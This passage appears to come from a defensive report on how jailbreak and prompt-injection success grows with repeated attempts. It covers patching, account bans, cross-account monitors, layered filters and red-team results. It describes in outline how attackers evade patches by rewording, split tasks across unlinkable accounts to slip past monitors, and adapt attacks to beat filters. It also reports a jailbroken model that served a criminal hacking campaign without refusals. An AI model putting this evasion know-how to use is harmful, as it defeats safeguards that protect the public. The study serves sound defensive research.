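A single exploit may fail on a particular request or model, but someone who copies exploits can try many. If they have 70 jailbreaks that each work on 3% of requests and fail independently, at least one will work on 88% of requests. If the 70 are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea work on the same requests, the figure is only 26%. The second case may be more realistic, since many supposedly new jailbreaks are rediscoveries of old ones.

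Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, measured how much such a stock would help somebody with no skill in writing jailbreaks. They gave a simple learning program 70 known jailbreaks and no information about which ones worked. The program learned which to favour on each model by trial and error on practice requests. The average success rate over 15 open models reached 97%. On models with stronger safety training, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the researchers report a gain of around 40% over the jailbreaks with the best average results across all the models. Much of the benefit of a large stock therefore came from matching the jailbreak to the model, and the best match was often not the obvious choice.

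The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The models ran at temperature zero, so a jailbreak that worked once on a request should work every time. The program also used a second language model to check whether each attempt had succeeded. A real novice would have to judge this alone, and might not notice that a confidently worded answer was wrong.

### Patching and rapid response

A developer can respond by patching exploits as they become public. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose building a defence around such patching instead of trying to make a model that resists every attack from the start. The developer reviews past conversations and finds a few examples of a new jailbreak strategy. A language model writes many imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the filter that screens incoming queries, using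 the imitations and harmless queries, and adjusts its threshold so that it blocks about as many queries as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three models, using new harmful requests for the final test. After the filter had trained on one example of each strategy and its imitations, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. They also tested altered versions of the strategies that the filter had not seen, such as ones with an extra layer of encoding. Success on these fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of attack, adding 1,000 imitations per strategy to the original training examples cut the success rate from about 12% to about 1.3%.

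If a developer deployed a patch this good before the 20,000 people in the earlier example tried the 75% exploit, about 60 would succeed instead of 15,000. About 1,000 would succeed if they all used an altered version of the exploit.

The results show that a patch can generalise from one request to others, and from one version of a strategy to versions that the researchers had chosen in advance, but they do not show that it generalises to a new strategy. No one tested the retrained filter against an attacker who adapted to its refusals, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design jailbreaks around it. A simpler filter that looked for patterns of characters was also good at stopping the original strategies, but it lost much more of its advantage on the altered ones.

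The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 is an example of a narrow patch. When Shen and colleagues asked it harmful questions directly, it answered 42% of them, but when they added one of the jailbreaks, it answered only 10%. It also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came with a jailbreak that no longer worked. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves rather than the harmful questions inside them.

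A safeguard patched against known jailbreaks is still vulnerable to rewording. When Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 48% to 78%, and a 10% change raised it to 86%. The average jailbreak's success rate rose less, from 10% to at most 39%. Fewer than ten rewordings were typically enough to beat the original prompt's success rate after the patch. Rare prompts also survived the patch better than famous ones. The best sampled prompts from small families of jailbreaks still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for the best from large families.

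A developer can block an exact prompt with almost no effect on legitimate users, because none of them need that text. Blocking the idea behind it is harder. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter broad enough to catch every such jailbreak would also refuse many people who only want a game or a story.

When building their test, Timm and colleagues expected exact public prompts to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. In most cases they therefore took the underlying mechanism and wrote a new version of it. Their 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, can form more than 100 million valid combinations, too many for a list of forbidden texts to cover. Reused mechanisms can also fail. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although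 it left out methods that adapt to the model's answers.

### Finding the exploit in time

A developer can patch only the exploits it knows about. Peng and colleagues list early detection and a process for updating safeguards quickly among the conditions for effective rapid response. They also warn against relying on rapid response where a single answer could do great harm, because the patch would come too late. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many answers over a long period, because the developer has a chance to step in before most of the damage is done.

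Researchers who report a jailbreak may not get a quick fix. Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for such reports. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers before release, yet he finds that they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and do not promise to act. An exploit already in circulation keeps spreading during these discussions.

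An exploit for one company's model may also work on a competitor's, which gives developers a reason to warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information about such exploits.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 10 June 2026. Within days, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past the model's filters, as Daily Security Review reports in *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026).

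On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was testing his access with a script and lost it at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time that day.

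In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company added that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Calling the jailbreak non-universal implies that it would be of little use to people with other requests. The comparison with other models concerns how much harm the exploit adds, which is a separate question. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous and available nowhere else.

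Hall (2026) gave a different picture on 16 June in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. He writes for 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, so he has an interest in the subject. He says that 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day, before anyone had developed new ones for it. 0DIN had earlier counted 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The fall suggests that Anthropic had blocked many old exploits, but the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum and the real drop from 91 may be smaller.

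The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Hall calls the jailbreak behind the suspension viral, but Anthropic understood that somebody had shared it with the government, so it is unclear how far it had spread among users. The suspension stopped anyone from reusing the jailbreak through Anthropic's services for almost three weeks, but it also stopped all legitimate use.

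### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Patches and suspensions have no effect on an open model that an attacker has already downloaded. The attacker can keep the old version, and exploits for it will keep working.

A recent criminal campaign shows how reliable an exploit can be in practice. *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* (Știrile ProTV) reports that Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, found a jailbroken version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash on an attacker's server. The attacker had used it against a European telecoms company and 13 related firms, and had gained access to millions of patients' medical records. One jailbreak prompt of 78,000 characters had disabled the model's refusals.

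Anna Pham, founder of Malbear Labs, said the agent did not refuse a single request in more than 70 sessions over more than two weeks. If the sessions were independent, 70 without a refusal give a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the share of sessions with a refusal, by the 3/n rule. All the sessions came from one operator with one set of aims, so they are better evidence of the jailbreak's reliability on that kind of work than of its universality.

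## Limits on attempts: detection, bans and layered filters

Most of the calculations so far put no limit on an attacker's failed attempts. On its own service, a company can record each failure and close the account long before attempt 1,000. How much this protects the model depends on whether the attacker succeeds before the company notices.

### A race between success and a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure leads the company to ban the account with chance q. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban. They can succeed on the first attempt, or they can fail without a ban and be back where they started, so

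S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) × S, which gives S = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

At p = 0.1% and q = 1%, S is 9%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed eventually. When p and q are both small, S depends almost entirely on their ratio, so either cutting p to 0.01% or raising q to 10% lowers S to about 1%.

After a ban, the attacker may be able to open another account. With m accounts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − S)^m, which is 61% for ten accounts and 95% for 32. Each account allows about 1/q attempts, or 100 in this case, so ten accounts are roughly equivalent to 1,000 attempts with no risk of a ban.

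Bans therefore work mainly by making failure expensive. An attacker who replaces every banned account needs 1/p attempts on average and loses (1 − p)q/p accounts along the way. If an attempt costs a and a new account costs c, the average cost of a success is

(a + (1 − p)qc) / p, plus the cost of the first account.

At p = 0.1% and q = 1%, the attacker loses about ten accounts. Replacing them costs about $100 if a new account costs $10, and about $10,000 if the company checks identities and a false one costs $1,000. If new accounts are free, a ban only delays the attacker for as long as it takes to open another.

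The formula also assumes that a ban takes effect at once. If the ban came a day after the failed attempt that prompted it, a program sending one attempt a second would make 86,400 more attempts and almost certainly succeed. If the service allowed only 100 attempts a day, the chance of success would be about 18%, twice the figure for an instant ban. A rate limit alone only slows an attacker down, but it makes a late ban much more effective.

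Bans are more effective against people searching for a jailbreak than against people copying one. In the earlier example, 1,000 people searching for an exploit together had a 95% chance of finding one. If every failure carried a 1% chance of a ban and nobody opened a second account, that chance would fall to about 61%. But someone who copied a jailbreak that works 20% of the time would still succeed before a ban 96% of the time.

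None of this applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. Nobody can ban the user, so q is zero and the earlier curves apply unchanged. An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on such a model in private, then try the best ones on a commercial service. If any of them transfer, the attacker starts with a much higher p.

### False alarms limit how readily a company can ban

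A company could make q very large by banning every account that sets off a filter, but it would lose many customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the newest Anthropic filter system it tested flagged 0.05% of production queries. If these flags fell at random on harmless queries, a customer who sent 20 queries a day would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

A ban after three flags in a week would be much safer, affecting about one such customer in 18,000 each week. At p = 0.1%, an attacker whose failures set off the filter half the time would have only a 0.6% chance of succeeding before the third flag.

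Real false alarms, however, are more common on some topics than on others. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that an earlier version of the filters raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. If a chemist's queries set off the filter 1% of the time, the three-flag rule would give that chemist a 17% chance of a ban each week.

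A company can also restrict an account without banning it. OpenAI, for example, sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk, which should lower p for a suspected attacker without cutting off a customer who turns out to be innocent.

### Linking attempts across accounts

An attacker can stay below a threshold by spreading attempts over many accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses the term "stateful defences" for safeguards that judge a user's past queries together and block the user if they give enough evidence of misuse. It notes that attackers may try to evade these defences by rotating accounts. If the company could link an attacker's ten accounts and ban them all at the first detection, the chance of success in the example would fall from 61% back to about 9%.

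*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for such links. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each conversation is. The system then groups conversations with similar content across accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most traffic never reaches this last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

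The researchers tested the new monitor on attacks that split a hacking exercise into innocent-looking pieces and sent each piece from a separate account. They hid these among ordinary conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% at false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, and the standard one caught 75% at 2.7%.

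The advantage is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would also interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. That is too many for automatic bans, though the same signals could help a company decide which accounts to review.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Six people attacked successive versions of it for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak when they switched identities, so the monitor flagged more of their requests as related attempts accumulated. Best-of-N sampling should be detectable in the same way, since it consists of thousands of variations on one request, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

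*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a much harder case for the defender. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that ordinary users also make, and sends them through accounts that the company cannot connect. To stop the task, a monitor has to block at least one of these requests. If it can't distinguish the attacker's request from the same request by anyone else, it will block ordinary users too.

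They calculate the best result any monitor could achieve under these conditions. One version of their data has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one ordinary request for each piece. Blocking one piece of every task would mean refusing 91 of the 365 ordinary requests, or 25%. A company willing to refuse only 1% of them could stop a given task about 4% of the time, so the attack would succeed 96% of the time. If everyone could try each piece up to five times, the success rate would be 99.2% by their formula.

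A monitor can do much better if ordinary users return under familiar accounts while the attacker uses new ones, because it can treat new accounts as suspicious. But Sun and colleagues show that free retries remove this advantage, because even an attacker who learns only whether each request got through can find out which kinds of request and account work. In their tests, such an attacker succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed approach.

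They also tested ten policies, one adapted from Brown and colleagues' monitor. The policies were allowed to refuse at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1.47% in its most comparable test and relied on similarities between the attacker's requests.

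Bans may still help against repeated jailbreak attempts. These attempts all ask for the same forbidden thing, so each one is suspicious on its own and they are easier to link. Where attempts cannot be linked, Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs something more, such as reliable identification, a cost for new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identification would raise both c and the chance of linking accounts, but it would also reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users.

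### Whether filters miss the same attacks

Bans limit the number of attempts, while filters lower p on each one. Suppose a developer uses two filters, each of which misses 1% of harmful queries, and blocks a query if either filter flags it. If their misses are independent, only 0.01% of harmful queries get past both. More generally, if each filter has a miss rate of m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

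m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

With m = 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters. With a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing and the joint rate is 1%.

Some correlation between filters' misses is likely because some harmful queries are harder to recognise than others. If 2% of harmful queries are well disguised, and each of two filters misses half of these but catches everything else, each filter has a miss rate of 1%. Even if their misses are independent among the disguised queries, 0.5% of all harmful queries get past both filters, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

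On a fixed set of queries, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 1%, because each filter alone misses at most 1%. An attacker who looks for queries that fool both filters can raise the joint rate towards that limit. They can also change the set by sending only disguised queries, which in this example get past both filters 25% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of their test attempts. A model with no safeguards gave harmful help on about 16% of them. This figure is low because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. Refusal training reduced the success rate to 14%, adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other layers. How much the output filter adds depends on its miss rate on those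 attacks, which a test of the filter alone would not measure.

Anthropic later combined an ordinary filter with a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the model's internal activity as the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a filter's scores than two ordinary filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. This is good evidence that different kinds of safeguard make different mistakes on known attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to fool the probe.

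Developers can also save money by arranging filters in sequence. A cheap filter checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter, which decides whether to block them. An attack that the first filter misses never reaches the second. If their errors are independent, two filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss about 2%, while two that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless queries will together block only 0.01% of them, because both must flag a query to block it. Designers can make the first filter very sensitive to keep its misses rare, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. In Anthropic's newest system in the paper, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

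### Red-teaming Anthropic's filters

The first large test of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's name for these filters, used an early version that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

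None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But the filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released this version to the public.

An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's web announcement of the same name (2025) also gives the results of a public challenge that February, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

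*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four later tests, each with eight questions. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if the jailbreak drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
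| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a filter combined with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

A single filter replaced the separate ones because some attacks looked harmless in the part of the conversation that each filter checked. For instance, some answers made sense only alongside the question. Two filters that each check half of a conversation can therefore be weaker than one that checks all of it.

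The last system has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, and the questions and rewards also changed between tests. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the last system needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the first one did.

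The third system's zero covers only the reward programme. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, so developers have good reason to monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time.

The rates in these tests are also not per-query failure rates, because they count reusable jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers.

Real attackers would face obstacles that participants in the public challenge did not. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. The company points out that on its real service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters if it found a weakness. Participants averaged almost 900 exchanges each. If every failure had carried a 1% chance of a ban, only about one in 7,000 people who failed that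 often would have kept their first account.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, which can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

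Attacks on one defence succeeded 2% of the time when they came from a standard set and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Circuit breakers, a training method, failed on 52% of requests under random variations in Hughes and colleagues' tests and on 100% under adaptive attack here. The two tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much an attacker can gain by adapting attacks instead of varying them at random.

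Four of the 12 defences were separate filters. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, which is to be expected if an attacker can search for queries that get past all of them. They still consider filters useful against less sophisticated attackers.

People did even better than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and in a selected group of tests they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

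These results do not apply directly to the filters that protect large commercial models. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers, and many of the tests involved prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. The automated attacks on filters also used each filter's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. A customer of a commercial service would normally see only that the attempt had failed.

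The attackers also had large computing budgets and no accounts to lose. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, not how hard it was to break. Their success rates therefore show how high p can go after a long search, but not how many failed attempts a company could have noticed along the way.

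## Measures that report effort instead of one probability

Comparing attacks by their success rate at one fixed number of attempts can rank them in the wrong order. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes had a lower success rate than the trained attack at first but overtook it at 15 attempts. A tester who stopped at ten attempts would have concluded that the trained attack was stronger.

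Nguyen and colleagues produced a similar reversal by changing the limits on two attacks against Vicuna, a small open model. One attack keeps rewriting the request, and the other, DeepInception, places it inside a layered fictional story. When rewriting could draw up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one, rewriting led 64% to 32%. When each could draw up to five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

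The apparent strength of a defence also depends on the number of attempts. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before each answer, then attacked them with a program that invents its own jailbreak strategies. On a Llama model, the training cut the attack's success rate from 67.5% to 11.7% when the attacker had up to three attempts, a factor of almost six. With up to ten attempts, the rate fell from 90.8% to 38.3%, a factor of only 2.4.

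### Success at several numbers of attempts

The simplest improvement is to publish the attack-scaling curve, or at least a few points on it. Anthropic does this for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

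Success rates at three different attempt counts can reveal differences between targets that a single rate cannot. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacks would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate within 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

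The newest of these figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
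| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures cannot be compared with those for Opus 4.5 because they come from a different benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It replaced one on which Claude models had become almost impossible to attack successfully. Because Anthropic helped build the test, the company's lead may be smaller against attacks its developers have not seen.

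The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Opus 5's two figures are both for small numbers of attempts, so they leave its rate after many more attempts largely unknown. They would fit a model in which each attempt succeeds 5.6% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The overall rate would then never exceed 3.6%, however many attempts the attacker made. The figures would fit equally well if the chance of success followed a Beta distribution, in which case the rate would reach about 10% after 1,000 attempts.

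The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 3/n rule would still leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios vulnerable to similar attacks.

Other leading developers have published fewer results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found that the Opus 4.8 card gave prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test, and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

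Reporting on jailbreaks lags behind reporting on prompt injection. Anthropic's published rates for harmful requests are mostly for single queries. OpenAI summarises GPT-6 Astra's resistance to cyber jailbreaks with a single refusal rate, the 91.5% quoted earlier. The system card adds that Astra also resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer interactions, but this does not show how quickly the remaining risk grows with repeated attempts.

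### Attempts needed to reach a target

A tester can also choose a success rate, τ, and report how many attempts an attacker needs to reach it. Setting the SABER forecast from an earlier section equal to τ and solving for N gives

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α),

where n is the number of attempts per request in the small test and α is the fitted exponent. The public software package from Feng and colleagues includes a function for estimating this number.

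Feng and colleagues tested the formula in three cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts would give a 95% success rate. For random changes on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For requests rewritten by a trained model, it predicted 382 on the same Llama model, where the true number was 320, and 197 on GPT-4.1 mini, where the true number was 223. These are good predictions, but the true numbers were only 1.1 to 2.4 times the 200 attempts used to make the predictions.

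Small errors in α have large effects on longer extrapolations, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/α. In the earlier example, where attacks have succeeded on 35.8% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula gives about 500,000 attempts for 95% success, while the exact figure is 640,000. But if the test only narrows α to between 0.24 and 0.36, the estimate ranges from 120,000 to 4.2 million. The same uncertainty changed the forecast success rate at 10,000 attempts by only nine percentage points.

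The formula can give strange results, as the two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini show. Starting from the measured rates at 1,000 attempts, it gives about 2,900 attempts per request for random changes to reach 95%, and about 22 million for the trained attack, whose α is 0.16. Rounding α to two decimal places can by itself move the second figure anywhere between roughly 17 and 31 million. The sensible conclusion is that the trained attack will not reach 95% in any realistic number of attempts.

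If a filter always blocks some of the requests, the target may be unreachable, but the formula would still return a finite number because it assumes that every request can eventually succeed. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing a target that the attack reached during the test, and otherwise reporting "not reached within 10,000 attempts".

### Cost per success

Miah and colleagues measure effort by dividing the attacker's average budget per request by the success rate:

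cost per success = average budget / success rate.

The average number of attempts per request includes attempts on requests where the attack never succeeded. In the test with ten attempts, the attacker averaged 3.5 attempts per request against the ordinary Llama model and 8.0 after the extra training. Dividing by the success rates of 90.8% and 38.3% gives about 3.9 and 21 attempts per success. The training therefore increased the attempts per success by a factor of about 5.4, although it cut the success rate by a factor of only 2.4.

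If every request has the same p, the average number of attempts per success is 1/p wherever the attacker stops. When p varies, it depends heavily on when the attacker gives up. In the earlier two-group example, half the requests have a p of 2% and half have a p of 0.001%. An attacker who gives up on each request after ten attempts makes about 105 attempts per success. This rises to 165 with a limit of 100 and about 1,030 with a limit of 1,000, because nearly all the extra attempts go to hard requests. The same defence can therefore look about ten times as hard to break if testers set a higher limit.

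Miah and colleagues compare defences by dividing the cost per success with the defence by the cost without it. Across seven attacks that use multi-turn conversations or repeated searches, their training multiplied the cost by between 3.1 and 121.9. The largest figure rests on only two successes in 120 requests (1.7%). With one success, the multiplier would have been about 240, and with three it would have been about 80.

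The unit of effort also differs between attacks. It can be one turn of a conversation, a complete attempt or one step of a search. The multipliers compare defences under the same attack, but they do not show which attack takes the least effort, and a well-informed attacker would choose that one. One of the other defences multiplied the effort needed for one attack by 31 and for another by only 1.1, so an average over attacks would be a poor measure of the protection that defence gives.

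Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead lower the score for slow successes, on the grounds that each extra query gives the company another chance to notice the attack. Let S be 1 if the attack on a request succeeds and 0 if it fails, K the number of queries after the first, and N the largest number allowed. The score for each request is

max(0, S − c × (K/N)²),

and the cost-aware success rate is the average score. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so even a success on the last permitted query scores 0.8.

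The tests covered three attacks on three small open models. For PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, the cost-aware rate was exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate on every model, because the attack always used all 20 steps. The new measure therefore added no information about PAIR beyond the choice of c, yet it reversed some rankings. On a Mistral model, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 25%. The discount lowered PAIR's rate to 24.8%, putting it just behind, but with c at 0.19 PAIR would have stayed ahead.

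The discount also depends on the limit the tester sets. A success on the 20th query loses 0.2 if the limit is 20, but about 0.001 if the limit is 250. A discount based on the risk of a ban would be easier to interpret. If each failed query has a chance q of ending the attack, an attacker gets through 19 failures with probability (1 − q)^19. That is 83% at q = 1%, close to Menon and Cheng's 0.8, but 14% at q = 10%. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the cost-aware rate beside the ordinary one, which at least lets readers see how much the discount lowers the score.

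### The price of a universal jailbreak

Someone who wants answers to many harmful requests would rather find one jailbreak that works on most of them than a separate one for each. The FAR.AI leaderboard by Timm and colleagues estimates how much effort that search takes. For its July 2026 edition, a program assembled 1,000 jailbreak candidates at random from the 67 building blocks, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

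The researchers tested the candidates on four leading models in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests in each of the five fields. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones from that field. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. A candidate that reached the 75% cut-off on the full set counted as universal.

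| Model | Universal, from 1,000 random candidates | Universal, from 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The averages of $58 and $278 are the total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one can stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding it. Their attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on more requests, for a total of 103 each. This is enough to give an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, while keeping the chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time to 5%.

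The estimate multiplies four things:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The first screen saves most of the money. If 10% of candidates pass it, the attacker makes about 17.5 attempts per candidate on average instead of 103. The table shows the estimated cost in each field.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
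|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

Without the screen, the estimates are about five to eleven times higher where a jailbreak exists. Other settings also changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models, so the ranking is better supported than the figures themselves.

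The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. It raises the reported effort when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses. But someone drawing candidates at random from this pool would find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones were similar.

The figure of $14,200 comes from the 3/n rule. If no candidate works, the search cost is calculated as if the pool could have contained up to three successes. The result is a lower bound on the average cost for an attacker who searches the same kind of pool in the same way. It is not a minimum price for breaking the model, because a lucky attacker could succeed early and a different method could be much cheaper.

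If a company halved its price per query, the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model would also halve, even though its safeguards would be no weaker. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the estimates leave out the work of building them.

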